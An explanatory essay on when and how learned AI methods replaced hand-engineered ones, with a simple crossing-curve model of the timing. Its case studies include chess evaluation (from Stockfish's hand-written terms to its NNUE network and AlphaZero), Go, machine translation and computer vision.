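# How quickly learned methods replaced engineered ones across fields of AI

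## What counts as a crossover from engineered to learned methods?

In an engineered AI system, people write down the knowledge a task needs as rules, equations or numerical scores. In a learned system, they write a training procedure that extracts this knowledge from examples or practice. In fields as different as chess, computer vision and protein structure prediction, engineered systems gave the best results for years, sometimes decades, until learned systems overtook them. How long this change took depends a good deal on which event we count as its end.

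An *engineered method* relies on knowledge of the task that people wrote down. A *learned method* gets most of its knowledge of the task from training, either on data or through self-play, in which a program improves by playing against itself. The *incumbent* is the method with the best results in a field, or the one most people there use, before a switch. A *crossover* occurs when a learned method replaces an engineered incumbent.

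### The same pawn, scored two ways

A chess program needs an evaluation function, code that takes a position and returns a number for how good the position is for one side. Passed pawns strongly affect that number. A passed pawn has no enemy pawn ahead of it on its own file or the adjacent files, so no enemy pawn can stop it from reaching the last rank, where it usually becomes a queen.

In January 2004 a programmer asked on an internet forum what values to give passed pawns. Tord Romstad (2004), in *Re: passed pawn evaluation*, suggested starting with a bonus that depends on how far the pawn has advanced. The bonus increases if a friendly pawn stands beside or diagonally behind the passed pawn, if a friendly rook stands behind it, or if the friendly king is near and the enemy king far away. It decreases if an enemy rook stands behind the pawn or an enemy piece blocks its path.

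The source code of Stockfish 12, a free chess program from 2020 whose code Debian archives, contains much the same recipe with the numbers filled in. In the program's internal units, a passed pawn on the second rank is worth 9 points in the middlegame and 28 in the endgame, and one on the seventh rank is worth 277 and 260. Adjustments can outweigh this starting bonus. A pawn on the sixth rank starts with 171 middlegame points, and the code adds another 420 if the square in front of it is empty and the enemy attacks no square ahead of it on its own or the neighbouring files. The code adds nothing if the enemy attacks the square directly in front and no friendly piece supports the advance. This is an engineered method because a person can read each of these conditions, disagree with it and change it.

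Stockfish 12 also contains a learned method for the same job, a neural network. A neural network is a large formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set by training. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* (NNUE stands for "efficiently updatable neural network") describes a network that takes only basic inputs, essentially which piece stands on which square. The developers trained it on the evaluations of millions of positions. For each position, the training program compares the network's output with a target score from a search of moderate depth, then adjusts the weights slightly to shrink the difference. Nobody writes a bonus for passed pawns. If positions with passed pawns tend to have high target scores, the weights come to reflect that, but the effect is spread across the network and doesn't appear in any particular line of code.

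### Search goes with either

Both evaluation functions give a position a single score. To choose a move, a chess program uses search. It looks ahead through possible moves and replies, evaluates the position at the end of each line, and works backwards to find the move that leaves the opponent's best reply as weak as possible. Search needs the rules of the game and a lot of computation, and it works with either kind of evaluation function.

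Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, combined search with engineered knowledge. At its peak it evaluated roughly 200 million positions per second, according to undated notes by the science writer Michael Nielsen. It scored them using some 8,000 features, many of which its builders took from expert knowledge of chess. AlphaZero, a later DeepMind system, also used search, but it learned to evaluate positions through self-play, starting with only the rules.

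A learned chess program can also do without search during play. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) describes a network that was trained to imitate Stockfish 16's evaluations and picks moves without looking ahead. The network reached grandmaster level against humans on Lichess but remained weaker than Stockfish 16. So a chess program that replaces its hand-written evaluation with a network but still searches has crossed over only in its evaluation.

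### Degrees of learning

Few systems sit at either extreme. A simplified evaluation function shows where the degrees lie:

score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

Each f is a feature of the position, such as "number of passed pawns on the sixth rank", and each w is its weight. In a hand-written system, people choose both the features and the weights. In the next step toward learned methods, people still design the features, but a fitting procedure sets the weights from data. The programmer of the chess engine Slow Chess took this step after years of adjusting values by hand. In *Automatic Tuning & Learning for Slow Chess Blitz Classic*, the programmer recalls expecting some gain in strength but doubting that automatic tuning would do far better than the hand-set values.

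These two degrees are hard to separate in practice. Stockfish's developers tuned even their hand-written evaluation on Fishtest, a system that plays thousands of games to test whether a change helps, so the 171 points for a pawn on the sixth rank are not simply one expert's opinion. The method still counts as engineered because people decided to measure passed pawns, open files and exposed kings.

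In *end-to-end* learning, nobody designs the features either. Training adjusts the whole system at once, from raw input to final output, with no hand-designed stages in between. This approach is appealing for tasks such as speech recognition. The textbook chapter *Introduction*, from *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives the example of writing a program that detects a spoken wake word such as "Alexa". The microphone delivers roughly 44,000 numbers per second, and it is very hard to think of a rule that turns them into a reliable yes or no. An engineer would have to split the problem into stages and design each one, whereas an end-to-end system needs recordings labeled with the right answers and a network large enough to learn its own stages.

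A *hybrid* combines learned and engineered parts that do the same job. Stockfish 12 is a hybrid because it uses a hand-written evaluation for many positions in which one side is far ahead in material, and a neural network for most others. A program that joins a learned evaluation to a hand-written search is not a hybrid, since the two parts do different jobs. Nielsen uses the word more loosely and calls Deep Blue a hybrid because it combined expert knowledge with massive search. Under the definition used here, Deep Blue was an engineered system with a very fast search.

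A crossover changes where a system's knowledge comes from, but the learned system may be as narrow as the engineered one it replaced. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that as computation grows, the people building a system to predict protein folding need to know less about proteins, but the system still benefits from working only on proteins.

### Sutton's bitter lesson

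Much of the discussion of these changes goes back to *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by Rich Sutton (2019), one of the founders of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from rewards. Sutton concluded from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective".

Sutton's explanation is based on the falling price of computation. Researchers tend to work as if their computing power were fixed, in which case adding human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a system. But far more computation becomes available in slightly more time than a typical research project takes. Built-in knowledge helps at first and pleases the people who added it. Later, Sutton argues, it stops yielding gains and can even get in the way, because it complicates the system and makes extra computation harder to use. The breakthrough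 then comes from a rival approach that scales with computation. He allows that the two approaches need not conflict in principle, but he thinks that in practice they compete for researchers' time and loyalty.

Sutton's essay argues for two kinds of method that scale with computation, search and learning, though readers often take it as a claim only that learning beats hand-written knowledge. In chess, his first example, he credits "massive, deep search" for Deep Blue's 1997 victory and notes that learning played no big role. That victory was not a crossover by the definitions above, because Deep Blue's evaluation was hand-built; learned evaluation took over much later. For Go he credits search and self-play together. His speech example contains two changes, first to statistical models from the 1970s onwards and then to deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers), so anyone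 dating a single crossover in speech has to choose between them.

Sutton's distinction between computation and human knowledge also differs from the distinction between learned and engineered methods. Large language models are learned methods because training sets their weights, but they train largely on text that people wrote. In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), Sutton called it "an interesting question" whether such models are a case of the bitter lesson, since they use massive computation but are also a way of putting in a lot of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to supersede them. That would replace one learned method with another, so it would not be a crossover in the sense used here.

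The essay dates several past changes, such as Go following chess after a further 20 years, but gives only a direction for future ones, with no date or time scale. Sutton writes "ultimately" and "in the long run", and Nielsen points out that "ultimately" could mean five years or a hundred. Sutton's phrase about a typical research project comes closest to a time scale, but it concerns when cheaper computation arrives and leaves open how much of it any particular field needs. The timing of these changes has to come from the record of each field.

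### How researchers measure the contest

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test problems with an agreed way of scoring the answers, so that different groups can compare their systems. Without a benchmark or an equivalent, nobody can tell when a new method has matched an older one.

On many benchmarks the score is an *error rate*, the share of answers that a system gets wrong. The proportional drop in this rate matters more than the drop in percentage points. Going from 4% to 2% removes half of all mistakes, while going from 30% to 28% removes one in fifteen.

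Games use *Elo*, a rating scale on which the gap between two players predicts their expected scores. The usual formula for the stronger player's expected score, with a draw counting as half a win, is 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)), where D is the gap in points. A gap of 100 points gives about 0.64, which matches the conversion table in the rating regulations of the international chess federation, FIDE (2023). The formula can also convert a score into a rating gap. In one test of 60,000 games, Stockfish with its new network won 24,193 games against the version with hand-written evaluation, lost 8,543 and drew the rest. Its score of 63% corresponds to a lead of about 93 points. Elo measures players only relative to one another, so ratings from different pools of players can't be compared directly.

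*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a system. A rough estimate is the number of chips times the operations each performs per second times the running time in seconds. A hundred chips that each sustain 10¹⁴ operations per second for ten days perform about 9 × 10²¹ operations. Training compute excludes computation at the time of use, such as Deep Blue's search of 200 million positions per second. Sutton's argument covers both kinds of computation.

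### Four dates for one crossover

A crossover has at least four dates. *Parity* is when the learned method first equals the engineered method on the field's accepted measure. *Research majority* is when more than half of new research in the field uses learned methods. *Deployment* is when the learned method enters the leading product or general use. *Removal* is when developers delete the engineered part from the leading system.

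In the invented field of apple sorting, the best machines since 1995 have relied on rules about colour and shape that engineers wrote. In 2006 a university group enters the first neural network in the field's yearly benchmark, where it makes twice as many mistakes as the rules. A network matches the rules in 2012, at an error rate of 4%. By 2014 most new papers on apple sorting use networks. The market leader sells its first machine with a network in 2017, but keeps the rules running alongside it to catch bruised fruit until it deletes them in 2022.

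| Date | Year | Years since the first network | Years since parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 2012 | 6 | 0 |
| Research majority | 2014 | 8 | 2 |
| Deployment | 2017 | 11 | 5 |
| Removal | 2022 | 16 | 10 |

Counting from the first network, the change took six years if it ended at parity, eight if it ended when the field had switched, eleven if it ended when the factory began running both systems, and sixteen if it ended when the factory stopped doing so. A researcher who saw the field switch within two years of parity would remember the change as sudden, while an engineer who maintained both systems at the factory from 2017 to 2022 would remember it as slower. Counting from 1995 makes every figure longer, because 17 years then passed before anything equalled the rules.

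Real fields may not go through the stages in the same order as the apple sorters. A company may put a learned system into its product before most academics have switched, and removal may never happen. Parity also depends on the test conditions. Stockfish's developers noted that the size of their network's lead varied somewhat with the hardware. Removal can also come long after the learned method performs better. The developers kept the hand-written evaluation for five releases after adding the network. When they took it out, Stockfish's *Remove classical evaluation* estimated that it still added roughly 2 Elo, while making up about a quarter of the program's code.

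## Why do learned methods start behind and then overtake?

In the apple-sorting example, the first neural network made twice as many mistakes as the hand-written rules and needed six years to catch up. Real learned methods have often followed the same pattern. They start behind because they have to learn from examples what an engineer already knows, but they can overtake engineered methods because the engineer's knowledge is incomplete.

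Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, reproduced both effects in a small simulation. They generated data in which only 10 of 1,000 possible factors affected the outcome, then compared models that predicted it. An "oracle" model contained exactly the right ten factors. An "expert" model contained nine of them and one wrong one, as a knowledgeable but fallible designer might choose. A flexible model contained all 1,000 factors and had to learn from the data which mattered. It needed 1,500 observations to do as well as the oracle did with 15. Regularisation, which in this case pushes the weights of unhelpful factors towards zero, cut that number to 175. The expert model beat the regularised one while data were scarce, but it soon stopped improving because it lacked the tenth factor, and the regularised model overtook it with more data.

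More flexible methods need more computation as well as more data. The computation needed to train a network is roughly proportional to its number of weights times the number of examples, and Thompson and colleagues argue that the number of weights has to grow at least as fast as the number of examples. Ten times as much data then takes at least a hundred times as much computation.

### The crossing-curve model

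Suppose that the engineered method has a constant error rate E, however much computing power its users have. The learned method's error L falls as its training compute C grows:

L(C) = F + k · (C/C₀)^(−a)

Here C₀ is the compute of the first serious attempt. F is a floor that the error never goes below, k is how far above that floor the error starts, and the exponent a determines how fast that distance shrinks. With a = 0.15, every tenfold increase in compute removes about 29% of the remaining distance.

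The two methods are equal when L(C) = E. Solving for compute gives the crossing point, C*:

C*/C₀ = (k / (E − F))^(1/a)

If the compute behind the leading learned system grows by a factor g each year, the system reaches the crossing point after t* years:

t* = ln(C*/C₀) / ln g

Suppose an engineered method has an error of 25% and a learned method has an error of 10% + 60% · (C/C₀)^(−0.15), where C is compute and C₀ is the starting compute. The learned method starts at 70%. To reach 25%, the part of its error above the 10% floor must fall from 60 points to 15, a factor of 4, which requires 4^(1/0.15), or about 10,000, times the original compute. This takes about 6.7 years if compute grows fourfold a year, close to the 4.1-fold annual growth for notable AI models that Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) cite in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. If compute only doubles every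 two years, it takes about 27 years.

The crossing date depends heavily on the exponent. With a = 0.10 instead of 0.15, the learned method needs about a million times the original compute to catch up, which takes 10 years at the faster growth rate and 40 at the slower one. Yet after a year of fourfold growth, the two versions of the learned method would differ by less than four points, at about 59% and 62%.

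Real exponents are hard to measure this precisely. Thompson and colleagues fitted one to published results on ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising objects in photographs. Their central estimate implies that halving the error takes about 500 times as much compute, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 130 to about 15,000 times. Poor training makes the exponent even harder to measure. *How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026), a guide for particle physicists, shows this with a toy experiment in which badly tuned runs fell further behind the true curve as they grew. A curve fitted to those runs would have the wrong exponent and might show no benefit from scale at all.

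### How a smooth curve can look like a jump

Most people follow a field through its best results, so they don't see a learned method until it leads. The table continues the example with fourfold growth.

| Year | Compute relative to C₀ | Learned method's error | Best result in the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 70.0% | 25.0% |
| 2 | 16 | 49.6% | 25.0% |
| 4 | 256 | 36.1% | 25.0% |
| 6 | 4,096 | 27.2% | 25.0% |
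| 8 | 65,536 | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| 10 | about 1 million | 17.5% | 17.5% |

The learned method improves by 20 points in the first two years, but the record doesn't change. The record only starts to fall between years 6 and 8, when the learned method improves by less than 6 points.

A single large project can make the change look more abrupt. At 1,000 times the original compute, the learned method's error is about 31%, while the record is 25%. If one group then uses 100 times as much compute as anyone before it, the learned method's error drops to 21% in a single paper, which sets a new record. The group has skipped about three years of ordinary growth, but its result lies on the same smooth curve as the earlier ones.

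How a benchmark is scored can also produce a jump. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) considers a task with r steps, each of which the system gets right with probability q. If only a fully correct answer counts, the score is q^r. With 20 steps, raising q from 90% to 99% lifts the score from 12% to 82%.

### Crossings by amount of training data

Researchers have measured several crossings directly, more often by varying the training data than the compute. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (Koehn and Knowles, 2017) compared neural translation with the incumbent, phrase-based statistical translation, which pieces sentences together from short phrases. The statistical system also learned from translated texts, but people had designed its stages and features, so it was partly engineered and partly learned.

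Koehn and Knowles trained a neural and a statistical translation system on the same English–Spanish texts, starting with about 0.4 million words and doubling the amount until they reached 385.7 million. They scored the results with BLEU, which rates a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a human one. On the smallest sample, the neural system scored 1.6 and the statistical system 16.4. The neural system turned "A Republican strategy to counter the re-election of Obama" into fluent but unrelated Spanish about a coordinating body and self-determination. It caught up with the statistical system at about 15 million words. It led by 25.7 to 24.7 at 24 million words and by 31.1 to 28.4 on the full collection.

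The statistical system gained about 1.2 points with every doubling of the data, but the neural system gained more and overtook it. Which system scored higher also depended on the test. When Koehn and Knowles trained German–English systems on medical texts and tested them on legal ones, the neural system scored 3.9 and the statistical one 10.2.

The crossing point of 15 million words didn't last long. Sennrich and Zhang (2019), in *Revisiting Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation*, suspected that earlier researchers had trained their small-data networks with settings meant for large datasets. They tested this on German–English transcripts of TED talks. With only 100,000 words of training text, a network with settings close to the 2017 ones scored 0, while a statistical system scored 15.9. Sennrich and Zhang then shrank the network's vocabulary, trained it on smaller batches and added much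 stronger regularisation, among other changes, nearly all from published work. The network's score rose to 16.6, and it beat the statistical system at every larger size they tried. The two crossing points aren't strictly comparable, because Koehn and Knowles used a different language pair and different texts. Still, a shift of more than a hundredfold suggests that a published crossing point partly reflects how well people knew how to train the new method at the time.

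An earlier study had found reversals among learned methods. In *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, Banko and Brill (2001) trained programs to choose between words that writers confuse, such as "to", "too" and "two". Other researchers had trained such programs on less than a million words, but Banko and Brill used up to a billion. The simplest program used only the words immediately before and after the gap. According to the companion paper, *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, it was among the best programs with a million words of training text and the worst with a billion. Using so little context probably helped it when text was scarce and held it back later, much as with the expert model in the simulation. Anyone who chose a program by its results at the usual training size would have chosen badly for a billion words.

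In computer vision, the two competing methods were both learned neural networks, but one of them, the convolutional network, has more of its designers' knowledge built in. It applies the same small filters across the whole image, which assumes that nearby pixels belong together and that an object looks the same wherever it appears. The other, the vision transformer, cuts the image into patches, processes them much as a language model processes words, and has to learn nearly all the spatial relations between them.

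*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) compared transformers with convolutional networks trained on subsets of a collection of 303 million labelled images. Among models that used similar amounts of compute, the transformer did much worse with 9 million images but better with 90 million or more. On the full collection, it needed a quarter to a half as much compute as the convolutional network to reach the same accuracy. A hybrid, in which a transformer processed the output of a convolutional network, did slightly better than a pure transformer at small amounts of compute, but this advantage disappeared in larger models.

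In specialised fields, methods that leave more to learning can still trail when data is scarce. *Evaluation and Analysis of Deep Neural Transformers and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) compares transformer and convolutional versions of a program that finds objects in satellite and aerial images, with almost the same number of weights in each. On one dataset, the convolutional version led by 11 points on a standard accuracy measure. On a larger dataset, the gap was narrower.

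### Rankings that change with compute

In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) looked for language model designs that start behind and overtake others as models grow. They trained more than 100 models from ten families of network design, with 15 million to 40 billion weights. One family, the Evolved Transformer, came from an automated search for better designs. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, its second-smallest version beat the standard transformer of the same size class by 66.2 to 65.3. In the largest size class, the standard transformer won by 81.5 to 78.3. The standard design was often not the best at a given size, but it gained the most of the ten from extra compute. Tay and colleagues suggest that this may explain why most leading language models of the time had fairly plain designs.

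A new method can overtake an old one only if its relative efficiency changes with scale. If it is five times as efficient at every scale, its curve runs parallel to the old one (on logarithmic axes, above the floor) and the ranking never changes. Gundlach and colleagues found both cases when they trained small language models of several designs. Changes to the transformer since 2017 saved about the same proportion of compute at every scale they tested. But the transformer's advantage over its predecessor, the LSTM, which reads text one word at a time, grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. They extrapolated that it would need about 77 times as much at the training budgets of 2017. The transformer already led in their smallest experiments, so any crossing would have happened at a smaller scale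 than they tested.

Learning curves cross often enough to mislead people who choose methods from small trials. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review, describes a comparison of learning methods in which the curves crossed in 15 of 36 cases. *LCDB 1.1* (2025), a database of such curves, includes a test of a common selection procedure that tries several methods on a little data, drops the worst and gives the rest more data. The procedure nearly always found the best or second-best method when the curves rarely crossed, but did so less often when they crossed a lot.

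### Where the model breaks down

The model's weakest assumption is that the engineered method never improves. If the engineered method in the worked example improved by half a point a year, the learned method would overtake it after about 8.2 years instead of 6.7. If it improved by a full point every year, the learned method would get within two points of it after twelve years but never catch it.

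Convolutional networks improved in this way after the vision transformer appeared. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) combined design choices that researchers had mostly studied separately, and the resulting network rivalled the leading vision transformers. For *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), Smith, Brock and colleagues trained convolutional networks on about 4 billion images. The best reached 90.4% on ImageNet using roughly 110,000 hours of processor time. By their estimate, two vision transformers that had scored 90.2% and 90.45% would have needed 120,000 and 280,000 hours on the same chips. Smith and colleagues had optimised their network for those chips, which gave it some advantage, but they also note that many earlier studies compared new transformers with the original version of an older convolutional design. The 2020 crossing may therefore partly reflect how much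 effort researchers had put into each side.

Data can also run out before compute does. Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they learn to predict each word, or piece of a word, from the ones before it. In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that such a model gains almost as much from reading the same text four times as from fresh text, but that the gains fade after that. In the formula they fitted, endless repetition is worth at most about 33 times the original text. Beyond that point extra compute stops helping, so a learned method that is still behind the incumbent stays behind.

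Scarce data can also change which learned method wins. Prabhudesai and colleagues trained 100 autoregressive models and 100 diffusion models, which learn to fill in randomly hidden words in any order. With 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text, the autoregressive models were far ahead after one pass through the data. They peaked after about 50 passes, then began to memorise the text. The diffusion models were still improving after 500 passes and ended slightly ahead. The compute needed for diffusion models to overtake grew roughly as U^2.174, where U is the amount of distinct text, so ten times as much text required about 150 times as much compute. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) also found in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* that more data delays the crossing, and that larger models bring it forward.

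This crossing is disputed for the same reason as the one in translation. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) attributes the diffusion models' advantage mainly to randomly hiding words, which acts as regularisation, and reports that autoregressive models with suitable regularisation do as well or better. Ni and colleagues had found that adding noise to autoregressive models helped but didn't close the gap. A small controlled comparison, *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), confirms that autoregressive models learn faster and overfit sooner, but it doesn't show how much they could gain from better regularisation. For now, the formula is best read as comparing two particular training recipes.

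A high enough floor rules out a crossing. If the learned method's floor in the worked example were 20% instead of 10%, with the same k, the crossing would take 12 years instead of 6.7, and with a floor of 25% or more it would never happen. It may not be possible to tell from early results whether a crossing will happen. A method with an error of 26% + 44% · (C/C₀)^(−0.225) stays within about half a percentage point of the original example for the first two years, yet it can never reach 25%. Examining the mistakes can help. When Banko and Brill examined the remaining errors of one program after a billion words of training, they judged that 42% came from sentences in which the clues available to the program weren't enough to determine the answer. More text would not fix those errors, but a program that used more of the sentence might.

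A learned method may also overtake an engineered one without being more accurate. *Understanding ML driven HPC* (Fox and Jha, 2019) places the crossover for networks that imitate scientific simulations at the point where the network gives better results than the simulation, equally good results with less computing, or faster results. A trained network can produce an answer many orders of magnitude faster than a full simulation, so speed alone may be enough. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* gives a break-even rule for language models of equal quality that also applies here. The extra cost of training, divided by the saving on each use, is the number of uses needed to break even. A network that costs $100,000 to train and saves $50 each time it replaces a simulation pays for itself after 2,000 uses.

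## How did learned evaluation take over in chess and Go?

In chess, a learned evaluation function had to be fast as well as accurate, because a program may evaluate many millions of positions before it makes a move. Researchers built learned evaluators in the 1990s, but the leading chess program didn't adopt one until 2020. Neural networks took over sooner in Go because nobody had written a good evaluation function for it by hand.

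### Alpha-beta search and hand-written evaluation

Most strong chess programs choose their moves by alpha-beta search, which looks ahead but skips replies that can't change the decision. Suppose White can play move A or move B. The program finds that after A, Black's best reply leaves White a pawn ahead. For B, the first reply it tries wins White's knight. Black could play that reply, so B must be worse than A, and the program can drop B without checking Black's other replies.

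Alpha-beta search skips the most positions when the program tries the best moves first. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so there are about 1.5 million ways to play the next four half-moves (two turns for each player). With perfect ordering, alpha-beta search finds the same best move after evaluating about 2,450 positions. Lai (2015) notes in *Giraffe* that this lets a program look about twice as far ahead in the same time.

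Chess programs follow captures until the position is quiet before evaluating it. If they stopped at a fixed depth, a line could end with a queen taking a pawn, and the evaluation function would count the extra pawn even if the opponent was about to take the queen.

Deep Blue ran this kind of search on 480 custom chess processors and beat Kasparov with two wins, one loss and three draws. People designed its evaluation features, but its builders had used automatic tuning for years. In 1988, the team behind its predecessor, Deep Thought, used a program to fit the evaluation function's parameters to about 868 grandmaster games, according to the notes to *DT eval tune*.

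Lai examined Stockfish's evaluation function in 2015, when Stockfish was the strongest chess program, and found nine parts. Besides the pawn terms, it gave each piece a basic value and a bonus for the square it stood on. It counted the squares each piece could move to, leaving out those that a less valuable enemy piece controlled. It penalised a king with attackers nearby, and it moved the whole score towards zero when the remaining pieces usually lead to a draw. Lai wrote that most other programs had much simpler evaluation functions because so many parameters are hard to tune by hand.

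### Learned evaluators before AlphaZero

In the mid-1990s, Thrun's *Learning To Play the Game of Chess* described NeuroChess, a neural network that learned to evaluate positions from complete games. The final position of each game had a target score of 1, 0 or −1, for a win, draw or loss. For each earlier position, the target was 0.98 times the network's own score for the position two half-moves later. This method, called temporal difference learning, spread information about the result backwards from the end of the game. NeuroChess learned to protect its pieces and its king, but it played terrible openings. It tended to move its queen to the centre immediately. Grandmasters put their queens there only when it is safe, so the network had learned to associate a central queen with winning.

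Thrun tested NeuroChess against GNU Chess, a program with a hand-written evaluation function. NeuroChess won 316 of 2,400 games (about 13%) when both programs looked two half-moves ahead, and 11 games when GNU Chess looked four half-moves ahead.

That second test was close to what NeuroChess would have faced in timed play. Its network took about a hundred times as long to compute as GNU Chess's evaluation function. With perfect move ordering, each extra half-move of alpha-beta search multiplies the search time by about six, so a hundredfold slowdown reduces the search depth by about two and a half half-moves. This is a rough estimate, because real programs don't order moves perfectly but also skip many lines for other reasons.

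KnightCap, a program from 1999, had a much better evaluation function but the same problem. It learned weights for 5,872 hand-designed features and reached the strength of an International Master, the title below grandmaster, after about 1,000 games on an internet chess server. Lai reports that it easily beat the top programs when they looked no further ahead than it did. Under tournament conditions it was weaker because its evaluation function was so slow.

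Lai's own program, Giraffe, left more to learning. Its network took 363 numbers as input, including the coordinates of each piece, how far each queen, rook and bishop could slide, and the least valuable attacker and defender of each square. It learned the rest through self-play. Lai judged the resulting evaluation function comparable to those of the best programs. But Giraffe as a whole played at about International Master level, while the best programs could beat any human while running on a smartphone. The next big advance came from Go, where programmers had already given up on hand-written evaluation.

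### Go and Monte Carlo tree search

In Go, two players place stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines and try to surround territory. In *Learning to Evaluate Go Positions via Temporal Difference Methods*, Schraudolph, Dayan and Sejnowski (2001) write that the methods of computer chess failed in Go because there are too many legal moves for a chess-style search, and because stones far apart on the board affect one another, which makes positions extremely hard to evaluate. They trained neural networks to evaluate positions, but Lai reports that this approach reached only a low level of play.

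Monte Carlo tree search avoided the problem because it needs no evaluation function; a program can score a finished Go game from the rules alone. The program plays many quick games, called rollouts, from the current position to the end and scores each move by how often it leads to a win. It plays more rollouts for moves that have done well, but still tries the less explored ones occasionally. Originally, the moves in rollouts were random. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, Rémi Coulom named the method in 2006, the same year that Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári introduced the most widely used rule for choosing which move to try next.

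Go programs then improved steadily. Gelly and Silver (2011), in *Monte-Carlo tree search and rapid action value estimation in computer Go*, report that MoGo was the first program to reach master level on a small 9-by-9 board. Gelly, Kocsis and colleagues (2012), in *The grand challenge of computer Go*, wrote that the best programs were beginning to challenge top professionals.

Neural networks were first used in these programs to guide the search. A network trained on records of expert games can predict the next move, which lets the search concentrate on likely moves. *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2014) reports that a small network predicted 34.6% of expert moves in 2008, about the same as the 35% that the program CrazyStone achieved with a large collection of common patterns. Deeper networks did much better, and *Convolutional Monte Carlo Rollouts in Go*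 (2015) reports a best accuracy of 57.3% by then.

DeepMind's AlphaGo added a second network, which estimated who would win from a given position. AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016. Whether this was a jump above the earlier trend depends on how one draws the trend. AlphaGo combined learned and engineered methods. It evaluated a position by averaging the second network's estimate with the result of a rollout, and it chose the moves in its rollouts partly using hand-designed patterns.

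DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, published in October 2017, dropped the rollouts, the patterns and the human games, and learned entirely through self-play. KataGo, an open-source program David Wu published in 2019, kept the self-play but brought back some knowledge of Go. Wu gave the network extra inputs, such as which stones the opponent could trap, and trained it to predict who would own each point at the end of the game. KataGo needed about a fiftieth as much computing as comparable programs.

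### AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) applied the AlphaGo Zero method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). The method's convolutional networks seemed less suited to these games than to Go, because they apply the same filters everywhere on the board. Go's rules are the same at every point and depend on neighbouring points, but in chess, pawns move differently on different ranks and a queen can cross the whole board in one move.

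The program AlphaZero has a single network that takes a position and returns a probability for each move and an expected result. A tree search uses both, without rollouts. During training, the program plays itself and adjusts the network so that its move probabilities are closer to each move's share of the search's visits, and its expected result is closer to the game's actual result. The search picks better moves than the network alone would, which gives the network a better target to train on, and each improvement in the network also improves the search.

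Silver and colleagues used 5,000 specialised chips to play AlphaZero's training games and 64 newer ones to train its network. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training. In a 100-game match, it won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none, equivalent to a lead of about 100 Elo. It examined 80,000 positions per second, while Stockfish examined 70 million.

AlphaZero reached parity with Stockfish under particular conditions. It played the version of Stockfish that had won a championship in 2016. Stockfish had one gigabyte of memory for storing positions and exactly one minute for every move, so it couldn't save time for difficult ones. The two programs also ran on different kinds of hardware. Since they differed in both evaluation and search, the match couldn't show which made the difference. Silver and colleagues argued that the match cast doubt on the common belief that alpha-beta search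 was the best choice for chess.

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source version of AlphaZero, made it possible to test the approach in public tournaments. The main one is the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), which ends each season with a match between the two best programs. Leela first reached this final in early 2019 and lost to Stockfish 50.5 to 49.5 (Chessdom, *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*). It won the title in season 17. In 2020 it also won a 200-game match on Chess.com (*Leela Chess Zero Beats Stockfish 106-94 In 13th Chess.com Computer Chess Championship*). Stockfish then won their TCEC rematch 53.5 to 46.5 (*The TCEC18 Computer Chess Superfinal*). Each of the last two results amounts to a lead of only 20 to 25 Elo. For about a year and a half, Leela's learned evaluation function with a slow search was nearly equal to Stockfish's hand-written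 one with a fast search.

### How NNUE works

Leela's network was far too slow for alpha-beta search. In 2018 the shogi programmer Yu Nasu designed NNUE, a network that was fast enough, and shogi programs soon used it inside a search taken from Stockfish. *Stockfish NNUE*, a page on a wiki for chess programmers, describes the network's move to chess. Motohiro Isozaki, who wrote one of these shogi programs, predicted that NNUE would make Stockfish about 100 points stronger. In 2019 Hisayori Noda built NNUE into a copy of Stockfish 10, partly to give something back to the Stockfish community.

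Each input to the network is either on or off and stands for a combination such as "white king on g1, white knight on f3". For each of the 64 squares the king can occupy, there are 640 combinations of another piece and its square, plus one input left over from shogi. That makes 41,024 inputs for each of the two kings. At most 30 can be on at once for either king, because a chessboard never holds more than 30 pieces besides the kings.

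The first layer of the network has 256 weights for every input. For each king, it adds up the weights of the inputs that are on, which gives 256 sums. When a knight moves, only two inputs per king change, so the program subtracts the weights for the square the knight left from the sums and adds those for the square it reached. This takes about 1,000 additions and subtractions for both kings, whereas applying every weight to its input would take 21 million multiplications. When a king moves, the program rebuilds that king's sums.

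The method suits alpha-beta search because each position the search visits differs from the one before it by a single move. The later layers turn the 512 sums into 32 numbers, then another 32, and finally one score, using about 17,400 multiplications. They use 8-bit integers, and an ordinary processor can multiply many of these in one instruction.

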